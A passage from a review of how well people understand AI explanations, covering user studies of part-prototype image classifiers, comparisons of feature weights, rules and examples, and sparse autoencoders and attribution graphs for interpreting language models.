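In the *distinction* task, participants tried to pick the correct species from four options without seeing the species' names. They were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. With ProtoTree, a person had to get two yes-or-no decisions right to reach the correct species. If both were equally hard, people got each one right only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

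Participants who saw only heat maps from GradCAM, a method that highlights important regions of an image, chose the correct species 71.2% of the time. They finished the study in about seven minutes, compared with nearly 14 for those who saw ProtoPNet's explanations. The methods explained different networks and used different displays, so this doesn't prove that heat maps are better in general. But the extra content of a prototype evidently gave people no clear advantage.

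### Do people see the same similarity?

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching patch. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A person looking at a ProtoTree match can therefore infer almost nothing about how highly the model scored it.

Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet, but this result is less certain. The correlations were −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task. These p-values match a calculation from only ten data points, which suggests that the researchers compared the prototypes' ten ranks with people's average ratings. If rank 1 is the model's best match, a negative correlation would mean that people and the model agree, which would also explain why the paper specifically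 reports no significant negative correlation. With ten points, only a correlation stronger than about −0.63 would be significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate agreement.

ProtoTree's poor results could have come from asking participants to rate each match separately, which ignores the tree's structure. Kim and colleagues therefore ran another version of the agreement study in which participants followed the path in order and selected the first step they disagreed with. Accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 53.6% in the original version, and neither was significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood decision trees well enough. The problem was more likely in the individual tests, because someone who can't tell whether a photograph contains a certain patch can't follow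 even a short path.

The ProtoPNet and ProtoTree studies tested only laypeople looking at birds, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are far from real uses. Participants had difficulty using the explanations but still valued them. On average, they said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

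### Close matches and correct guesses

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised HIVE for using a rating scale, which people may understand differently, and for hiding the similarity scores that the models use. They also objected to marking each patch with a rectangle, because it can include part of the bird even when the model matched only the branch behind it. They outlined the exact area of strong similarity instead.

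Their own experiments covered birds, cars and a small set of cats and dogs. In one, people saw two prototypes and decided which, if any, showed a relevant part of the animal or car. In another, they saw two prototypes, each paired with its matching patch, and decided which pairs, if any, showed similar things. In a third, they saw the ten prototypes with the strongest matches and guessed the model's output. The table includes TesNet, a model related to ProtoPNet that is designed to make the prototypes of each class represent different things.

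| Model | Prototypes that people accepted | Matches that people called close | Outputs that people guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

No model did better than 43% for close matches, yet people guessed almost all of ProtoPNet's outputs because they could do so without understanding the pictures. Each prototype came with its class number and a percentage that showed how strong the match was. If seven of ten prototypes belonged to class 12, a participant could answer "12" without looking at the birds. ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes, so each one came with three class numbers, and people did much worse. Davoodi and colleagues also made guessing easier by using only images for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's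 output.

The model can also choose the right species without close matches, as long as that species' prototypes are closer than the others. In the blackbird example, suppose that the squared distances were 1 and 2 for the blackbird's prototypes and 4 and 5 for the crow's. All four matches would be poor, but the model would still choose the blackbird, with a total of 1.10 to the crow's 0.41. Davoodi and colleagues saw this when they trained TesNet on seven kinds of animal with one prototype for each. It was about 88% accurate, although the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the patches they matched.

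People who score high at guessing the model's outputs can therefore follow the final addition, but their scores are poor evidence that they know what the model detected. This matters if someone wants to check whether the model relies on a leaf.

The study also shows why a small vocabulary doesn't guarantee a small explanation. When Davoodi and colleagues kept only ProtoPool's ten strongest matches for each bird, the model's output stayed the same for 12% of photographs, and keeping 100 of the 202 prototypes raised this to only 39%. A yellow wing that many species share does little to distinguish them, so the model probably needs many such parts together. The test may be somewhat unfair to ProtoPool, because the ten strongest matches overall are not necessarily the ten in the predicted species' slots. But those ten slots show only how that species got its score, and the reader would still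 have to look up the competing species.

### Red feet or webbed feet

Even when two patches clearly look alike, a person may not know which property made the model match them. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prototype that shows red, webbed feet. A person might assume it stands for webbed feet, but the photographs from other species that matched it best had red feet.

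One method labels each prototype with the visual properties that affect its similarity score. It slightly changes the colour, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and measures how far the score falls. Suppose the feet score 4.0 in the original photograph, 1.5 after a change of colour and 3.8 after a change of shape. Colour then has an importance of 2.5 and shape only 0.2. To compare the properties fairly, the researchers adjusted the strength of the changes so that each altered the network's features by the same amount on average.

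The labels can also distinguish prototypes that look the same. The ProtoPNet in this study had several very similar prototypes for the white pelican, some of which depended mostly on colour, one on texture and another on shape and contrast. But 63 of the 9,000 possible pairs of prototypes from the same species were identical, so some of the ten units in an explanation may add nothing.

Nauta and colleagues didn't test whether the labels help people. They argue, correctly, that people can't say which properties matter to a model, but people could still have tried to predict the model's matches with and without the labels. Five scores for each of ten prototypes would add 50 numbers to the display. Showing only the most important property, such as "colour" or "shape", would add one word per prototype and might be enough.

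A list of five properties can also omit the one a prototype responds to. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with JPEG compression, which shrinks image files but leaves faint traces in the picture. They compressed the training photographs of 100 bird species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. The resulting ProtoPNets found strong matches in compressed test photographs, but the scores fell sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The prototypes had partly become detectors of compression. A heat map would still highlight the bird's wing, and the closest label might at best be "texture".

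In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise that people can't see to a few patches of each photograph. ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head with the bird's stomach, and gave this match a higher score than it had given the real head before. It still named the right species in every example, so measuring its accuracy wouldn't have revealed that the explanation no longer made sense. Someone has to add such noise deliberately, but differences in compression can arise by accident, for instance when two hospitals save their scans in different formats. A mismatch in a scan would be harder for a doctor to spot than a head matched with a stomach is for a layperson. Training with altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

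Newer models still have unclear parts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) says that PIP-Net users often encounter prototypes without a clear meaning, and presents YoursProtoP, a version of PIP-Net that adapts its prototypes to each user through interaction. This could reduce the mismatch between what a person and a model treat as similar, since people can object when a prototype combines things they consider different. But they can object only to differences they can see, so their feedback would probably not reveal a prototype that responds to JPEG compression.

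## Features, rules and examples tested side by side

People who struggle with part-prototypes might do better with another form of explanation, such as feature weights or rules. Most of the experiments described so far don't show whether they would, because each mainly tested variants of a single form. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people five kinds of explanation for the same tasks and measured how much each helped them predict a model's output.

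### Five ways to explain a film review

The experiment used two networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

| Explanation | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Five words or columns, each with a weight, plus a baseline and the total |
| Rule | Conditions under which the model would very probably give the same output |
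| Prototype | The most similar of the model's typical cases, with up to six importance scores |
| Decision boundary | Up to four small edits to the input, the last of which reversed the output |
| Composite | All four kinds, with only the last step of the decision boundary |

The feature weights came from LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each and fits a linear model to the results. The rules came from Anchor, which also tests altered copies but looks for conditions that keep the output the same.

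The prototypes came from a network somewhat like ProtoPNet, but one that compares whole cases instead of parts. It had 40 prototypes per class for reviews and 20 for incomes, and gave each input the class of the nearest prototype. This network was a separate model, so the prototype group had to predict slightly different outputs from the other groups. The two models were about equally accurate, at 81.9% and 83.5% for incomes.

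### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

LIME's display includes the model's predicted output, so someone who sees the display for a review can report that output without understanding anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore never showed explanations for the outputs that people had to predict.

In the test with new inputs, participants first studied 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. They could not look at the studied cases while predicting. Only the explanations were added between the two rounds, so Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to them.

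In the test with changed inputs, participants saw a case, its true answer, the model's output and an altered version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The explanation stayed in view this time. The model gave the same output for half of the altered cases, so always repeating the original output would have scored 50%.

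The researchers also made the model's correct and incorrect outputs equally common. Otherwise, people could have scored well by judging for themselves whether a review was positive. Participants had to answer every question, so rules that apply to only a few cases had no advantage.

### Two significant results

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice with different data and explanations, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants received explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. The paper doesn't specify whether its interval figures are half-widths, but its p-values are consistent with this.

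| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | New inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Feature weights | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Rule | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
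| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

The first two columns of results group the answers by type of data, and the last two group them by type of test. Only the bold figures are statistically significant. Feature weights helped with incomes by somewhere between 2 and 20 points, and prototypes helped with changed inputs by somewhere between 1 and 18 points.

Even these results are uncertain. With ten estimates per grouping, the Bonferroni correction that Lage and colleagues used would require a p-value below 0.005, but these two p-values are 0.014 and 0.032. Each combination of data and explanation also had only about four tests, so one unusually able student could have shifted a result.

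The results also do not show that feature weights are better than prototypes for incomes. The two improvements differ by 9.6 points, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 23 if the groups are independent. Two forms that work equally well can easily produce a significant result for one and a nonsignificant result for the other.

Prototypes and composites helped more in the test with changed inputs, where people could still see the explanations, than in the test with new inputs, where they had to remember them. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. A prototype is a whole case with importance scores, which is a lot to remember, and a composite is even more. Feature weights helped about equally in both tests. This fits the idea that larger explanations need to stay on the screen, but the difference for prototypes just misses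 significance (roughly p ≈ 0.06).

An explanation can be too short to help. In one example, the model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and the rule was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version began with "A teary film", so the rule no longer applied, and people could not tell from it that the output had become negative. After people had seen their explanations, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct. Such a rule identifies what is enough to keep an output, but to predict a change, a person needs to know what the output depends on.

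### Rules and examples for an insulin dose

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compares rules with examples in two experiments. Participants without diabetes imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose whether to take more or less insulin than usual. A fictitious system advised them, using factors such as temperature, sleep and exercise. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. The 45 people in each experiment were divided into groups that received rules, examples or no explanation.

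The first experiment tested whether people understood the system. Participants studied 18 situations along with the system's advice for each, then predicted its advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that had decided it. People who had seen rules named the right factor more often than those who had seen examples or no explanation (p < 0.001). Examples had no significant advantage over no explanation (p = 0.80).

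Neither form significantly improved people's predictions of the advice (p = 0.26). The paper prints the same F value for this test as for the test of naming the factor, apparently by mistake, so the size of the effect is unclear. The task may have been too intuitive for explanations to make much difference, since people without an explanation named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

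In the second experiment, the system was right only two-thirds of the time, and participants got feedback on their decisions during the practice phase. Both rules and examples made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) but borderline for rules (p = 0.049), and the rules result excludes one participant who rarely followed the advice. The difference between rules and examples was not significant (p = 0.07). Neither significantly improved the number of correct decisions (p = 0.19).

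The group with rules also rated their understanding of the system higher than the group without explanations did (p = 0.001). But people's ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007).

### Two neighbours and their true answers

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer advantage for examples. Its 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, judged either whether people earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions matched a biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with a model's prediction. For eight of the cases, LIME showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, participants saw the two most similar cases from the training data,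 with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

The researchers included many cases that the model got wrong, so its accuracy in the experiment was only 62.5%. The table gives people's average accuracy with standard errors.

| Help | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% ± 2.9 | 60.0% ± 4.4 |
| Prediction and feature weights | 60.6% ± 4.2 | 64.4% ± 4.3 |
| Prediction and two examples | 71.1% ± 2.9 | 71.2% ± 4.6 |

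People who were shown examples did better than either people or the model working alone, which few earlier studies had achieved. Their improvement over people working alone was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because the sample was small.

The main difference was in the cases the model got wrong. Compared with working alone, people's accuracy on these cases fell by 23 to 24 percentage points with feature weights but hardly changed with examples. Participants thought aloud, and several deferred to the model when they had no strong view of their own and could not judge the weights.

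The examples had a second advantage, because their true answers could reveal that the model had been wrong about similar cases. Chen and colleagues report counts that show how much this mattered.

| When the model was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | 16 of 78 (21%) |
| Examples, model wrong about both | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Examples, model wrong about one | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Examples, model right about both | 9 of 33 (27%) |

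People caught the model's errors about as rarely with examples as with feature weights, unless the model had been wrong about both neighbours. Knowing about those two mistakes may not explain the whole advantage, because the cases may also have differed in difficulty. But a warning such as "the model got both of the most similar cases wrong" might have helped the feature-weight group just as much.

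This may also explain why examples made people follow the insulin advice more often. Those examples showed only cases where the system's advice had been correct, so they could not expose a mistake. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which found no advantage for examples over feature weights. That study used only examples the model had classified correctly.

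A larger experiment, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, showed 501 people heat maps, similar examples or concepts found inside the network, and asked them to decide whether to trust a model about mushrooms. The examples generally improved decisions most, though the effects varied from one mushroom to another.

### What people prefer

*How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) studied preferences on a larger scale. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 455 people made 4,970 choices, each time picking the better of two explanations for a model's prediction. Each pair came from a pool of up to six methods. One method showed similar training examples, and the others marked parts of the input, for instance by highlighting words or colouring an image.

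| Data | Most preferred method | Chosen when available |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Examples | 89.6% |
| Heart recordings | Examples | 84.8% |
| Spoken words | Examples | 70.9% |
| Short texts | Highlighted words (LIME) | 70.4% |

The exception makes sense, because readers can understand a highlighted word immediately. A highlighted section of a heart recording means little to someone who doesn't know what a normal one looks like, but an example at least gives them something to compare it with. Jeyakumar and colleagues did not test tabular data, so their results don't apply to the income data in the other two studies.

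The participants never had to predict or correct an output. A photograph of another ship can make the output "ship" look convincing, but it doesn't show whether the model detected the hull or the water.

In the other studies, people's preferences did not predict their performance well. Of Chen and colleagues' 26 participants, 11 preferred feature weights, 10 preferred examples and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature weights had made better decisions with examples. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. For income predictions, prototypes received the lowest average rating (4.2) and feature weights the highest (5.4). An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to how well people predicted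 the model's outputs.

Professionals may want a different kind of explanation. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023) showed healthcare experts a dashboard with several kinds of explanation. The experts preferred a display that combined an explanation for the individual patient with a wider overview, and ranked it above both feature importance and examples.

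### Different winners for different questions

Whether a form wins depends on which outcome the researchers measured.

| Study | Preference or rating | Understanding of the model | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Feature weights | Feature weights for incomes, prototypes for changed inputs | Not tested |
| van der Waa and colleagues | Rules, for self-rated understanding | Rules for naming the factor, no winner for predicting advice | No winner |
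| Chen and colleagues | Almost even | Not tested | Examples |
| Jeyakumar and colleagues | Examples, except for text | Not tested | Not tested |

These results don't necessarily conflict, because predicting a model's output and making a good decision require different information. Feature weights and rules describe fairly directly how a model calculates, which is what people need to know to predict its output. To make a good decision, they need to know when the model is wrong, and even a perfect description of its calculation may not help with that. In the apartment experiments, people accepted an absurd price even though they could see the coefficients. A similar case with a known answer provides evidence about the world as well as about the model.

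Examples don't always lead to better decisions either. In HIVE, people identified birds more accurately with heat maps than with part-prototypes, and in the concept study, example images did about as well as concepts.

### The same information in two forms

None of these studies can settle which form is best, because the forms differed in the information they contained. An illustration from van der Waa and colleagues shows how hard this difference is to avoid. On a day when the temperature is 8 degrees, the system advises a lower dose. The rule-based explanation is that the system advises a lower dose below 10 degrees and a normal dose above 30. The example-based explanation describes a day at 7 degrees, when a lower dose proved correct, and a day at 31 degrees, when a normal dose did.

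| What the reader wants to know | From the rule | From the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at 9 degrees | Lower dose | Probably a lower dose |
| Advice at 29 degrees | Not stated | Probably a normal dose |
| Whether such advice was right before | Not stated | Yes, both times |

Both explanations have two units and mention one factor, but each gives information that the other lacks. If people follow the advice more often when they see examples, the reason could be the example format or the statement that the advice had worked.

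The other studies had larger imbalances. In Chen and colleagues' income task, each profile had nine features. The bar chart gave one weight for each, while the two neighbouring examples contained 18 feature values, two predictions and two true answers. The examples therefore had fewer units but more than twice as many facts. The two forms probably also differed in faithfulness, because LIME only approximates the model, whereas the examples were real cases.

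Hase and Bansal gave every group the same cases and the same number of explained examples. They did not equalise the number of units or facts, and they let people read at their own pace. They acknowledge that a comparison could control for reading time instead.

Two formats for the same information are easier to compare than two different forms of explanation. *EUCA* (2021) notes that decision rules and decision trees carry similar information, with rules usually shown as text and trees as a diagram. A researcher can convert a tree into rules without losing anything, then test which is easier to read. Feature weights and examples can't be compared this way, because there is no equivalent way to convert five feature weights into one past patient.

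### Varying form and size separately

Showing a reader equal numbers of weights and examples doesn't convey equal information about a model. Suppose a loan model adds up weights for eight yes-or-no facts about an applicant and approves the loan if the total is high enough. The eight weights and the threshold determine the output for all 256 possible combinations of answers, while eight past cases show the output for only 3% of them. A reader can work out some of the rest from those cases, but not all.

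An experimenter could instead measure how much each explanation reveals by giving it to a program that predicts the model's outputs as accurately as possible from the explanation alone. Each of six groups of people would see either weights or past cases, and either two, four or eight of them. The invented results below are for four weights or four cases, when guessing would score 50%.

| Form | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
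|---|---|---|---|
| Four weights | 80% | 70% | 20 of 30 points (67%) |
| Four past cases | 65% | 63% | 13 of 15 points (87%) |

People would predict the model's output better with the weights, but they would make fuller use of the past cases. Prediction accuracy matters to a designer who has room for four units, while how fully people use the units is closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's question about what people can process. Comparing results for two, four and eight units would then show whether people reach their limit sooner with one form than with the other.

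To test decisions as well, the experimenter could tell half of each group whether the model had been right about similar applicants. If people shown weights then caught as many errors as people shown past cases, the advantage Chen and colleagues found would come from that information rather than from the form of explanation. Half the participants could also have a time limit, because a form that works with unlimited time might fail for a screener with five minutes.

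Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Hase and Bansal's, which collected between 179 and 254 answers per group. Judging by the uncertainty in their income results, it would need nearly 700 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two forms of explanation.

Some newer methods combine these forms, which makes comparing them less relevant. Chen and colleagues' participants suggested highlighting the important words in examples. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) uses feature importance to choose which similar cases to show. The paper presents this as a step towards helping non-experts judge a model's predictions, but says more work is needed to address the gap between the quality of explanations and people's trust in them.

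## Features learned inside language models

Columns, words and past cases mean something to people before a model uses them, but the numbers inside a language model don't. Even GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, computes 768 unlabeled numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who study how networks calculate their outputs, have to find units in these numbers before they can explain the model.

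Researchers first tried the neuron, a component that outputs a single number, as the unit of explanation. Some neurons in image networks seem to represent one visual idea each, but neurons in language models are often *polysemantic*, meaning they are active for several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason, known as superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. A list of the most active neurons would therefore be short, but people could not interpret it.

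### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites the first network's numbers as a combination of learned features. It has many more features than there are numbers, but only a few are active at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two parts as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

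x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the model's numbers x into the code f, which has one entry per feature. The function σ sets negative entries to zero. The decoder then uses the code to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with many active features, and λ sets how much this matters.

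The invented SAE below has three features for a model with only two internal numbers. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same directions and both b terms are zero. The current token has x = (−1.1, 1.8).

| Feature | Direction | Direction × x | Entry in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | −1.1 | 0 |
| Insects | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Football | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.78 | 0 |

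The decoder returns 2.1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.26, 1.68). The squared error is 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.04. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the code, it adds 0.21, for a total of 0.25. The code can distinguish insects from football, which the model's first number can't do by itself because it is negative for both.

This common form of the penalty also distorts the code slightly. An entry of 2.05 would give an error of 0.0425 and a penalty of 0.205, which is a slightly lower total, so training makes the SAE understate how active its features are. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the largest entries.

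Training produces only directions. A person or another language model then gives each one the name shown in the table, after looking at texts on which it is active. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, people choose the names before training.

### Millions of features, dozens at a time

Vocabulary size and explanation size differ more here than anywhere else in this report.

| Model | Features available | Active per token, on average |
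|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, smallest SAE | 768 | 35 |
| GPT-2 Small, largest SAE | 98,304 | 44 |
| An 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 |

The first two rows are from Leask and colleagues and cover one layer. The last two are from Ameisen and colleagues, who used a related method across all layers. Between the two GPT-2 rows, the vocabulary grows 128-fold, but the number of active features grows by only a quarter. The reconstruction error falls by more than half, from 2.72 to 1.14.

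Nobody can learn a vocabulary of 30 million features. Looking at each one for a minute would take 57 years without a break. Readers therefore see most features for the first time in the explanation they are trying to understand, much as people in the alien experiments saw a new term with every question. The explanations are also large, since a prompt of 20 tokens with 235 active features per token has about 4,700 in total.

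### How much one feature covers

The number of units also depends on how broad each one is, and training an SAE doesn't establish how broad they should be. A larger SAE often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, it split into three features, for the letters, the digits and encoded text.

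Some splits are useful distinctions, but others make the model harder to understand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Each "say during" feature was active for only some of the prompts, and these features became narrower as the number of features grew. To know whether the model is about to write "during", a reader would have to know all of them.

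*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for US cities and another for New York. Both should be active on a text about New York. But if the New York direction includes what US cities have in common, the SAE can reconstruct the text's numbers with one active feature instead of two, which lowers the penalty. The US cities feature then stays inactive for New York. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

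A person who named this feature after seeing texts about Chicago and Houston would call it "US cities", since those texts don't reveal the exceptions. When the feature is inactive on a text about New York, a reader may conclude that the model hasn't recognised an American city.

### Looking for a definitive list

Splitting would be less of a problem if large enough SAEs learned the right features. Leask and colleagues tested whether they do, using eight SAEs of different sizes for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

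Their first method, *stitching*, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE lacked that information. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, and the added one duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted features by cosine similarity, the measure that Ramaswamy and colleagues used for concept directions. In GPT-2, they classed a feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

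Of the 1,536 features in the larger sparse autoencoder (SAE), 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar feature. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, and their errors didn't come only from having broader features.

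The second method tests whether features are atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* on the 49,152 feature directions of another SAE. It represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features.

| Original feature | Parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | German; scientist; fame; electricity; outer space; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Playing sport; leagues; Ireland; an initial R |
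| Android | Operating systems; phones; cities in California |

The sparsity penalty explains why large SAEs have features that combine concepts. For example, six features, three for shape and three for colour, can describe pictures of three shapes in three colours, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, each picture activates only one. The larger set has a lower penalty, although it contains no new information.

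To check that the parts made sense, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a language model, match each list of parts to its original feature. It chose correctly from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features, and parts such as "scientist" and "German" are enough to distinguish an Einstein feature from most others. The meta-SAE also captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts leave out a good deal of each feature.

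The evidence against completeness is stronger, at least for SAEs of these sizes. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes what it calls an atomic interpretable unit as a standard, and reports that SAE features contain hidden polysemanticity and redundancy.

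Atomic units would not always suit people. Most readers know "Einstein" as one item, a chunk in Miller's sense, and six parts such as "an initial capital E" would take longer to read and tell them less. They would need the parts only for certain questions, such as why suppressing a "German" feature changes what the model writes about Einstein.

### Charging for the size of the vocabulary

The nine coloured shapes beat the six separate features because the usual penalty applies only to active features, and a larger vocabulary costs nothing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to charge for both. They imagine sending a friend the decoder and the code for every token. With enough data, the codes make up nearly all of the message, so the length of the decoder hardly matters. For each active feature, the sender has to specify which one it is and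 how active it is. With D features available, L₀ of them active and B bits for each value, the code for one token takes at most about

L₀(B + log₂ D) bits

One published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, with 65 active per token. Its description length per token is 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits, using 7 bits for each active feature's value and 14.6 bits to identify the feature. Sending the model's 768 original numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits but would avoid the small errors the SAE introduces.

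Doubling the vocabulary adds one bit for every active feature, since log₂ D rises by one. To make up for this, the SAE with 50,000 features would have to describe a token with at most 62 active features instead of 65. Otherwise, the smaller SAE has the shorter description.

The same idea gives a rule for when to split a feature. Suppose 10% of pictures contain something blue and 10% contain a square. An SAE could have separate features for "blue" and "square", or three split features for "blue square", "blue, not square" and "square, not blue". A feature that is active with probability p takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average to encode.

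| How often blue and square occur together | Separate features | Split features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pictures (unrelated) | 0.94 bits, 0.20 active | 0.95 bits, 0.19 active |
| 9% of pictures (nearly always together) | 0.94 bits, 0.20 active | 0.60 bits, 0.11 active |

The ordinary penalty favours splitting in both rows because splitting lowers the average number of active features. Description length favours splitting only in the second row, where "blue square" is common enough to justify its own feature. Defined terms in the earlier calculation likewise save space only if they appear often in the rules.

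Ayonrinde and colleagues also tried the method on handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Each feature was a small fragment of a digit in SAEs with many active features, and close to a whole digit from the training data in those with very few. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits.

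Pen strokes are a sensible result, but counting bits suits computers better than people. Going from 25,000 features to 30 million adds only ten bits for each active feature, while a person would have almost 30 million more features to learn. Description length therefore probably understates how much harder a large vocabulary is for people. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed the measure partly to avoid expensive human ratings, so they did not check whether people find the shortest descriptions easiest to understand.

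They add the requirement that a reader can understand each feature without knowing which others are active, which fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's concern about interactions. A decoder that simply adds up directions meets this requirement. So does a tree in which "bird" can be active only if "animal" is, since a reader can understand each tree separately. Such a tree has a shorter description than unrelated features for "bird" and "other animal", even though two features are active for every bird.

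### From features to a graph

A list of active features doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. To trace these steps, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used *transcoders* instead of SAEs. A transcoder predicts the output of one part of the network from its input, so the transcoder's features can stand in for that part's neurons. They then drew an *attribution graph* for a single prompt.

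The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs, and errors, which represent whatever the features failed to reproduce. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another, equal to the first node's activation times a weight. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.5, the edge is 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.5 and a third feature subtracts 0.5, "say Austin" receives a total of 3 and is active if that exceeds its threshold.

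On a given prompt, the effects on a node add up, so a reader can consider them one at a time. This works because the method holds fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. The graphs don't explain how attention selects those tokens. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with three years to choose from, and correctly answered "(B)". The graph traced this answer to a feature for the option labelled B, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

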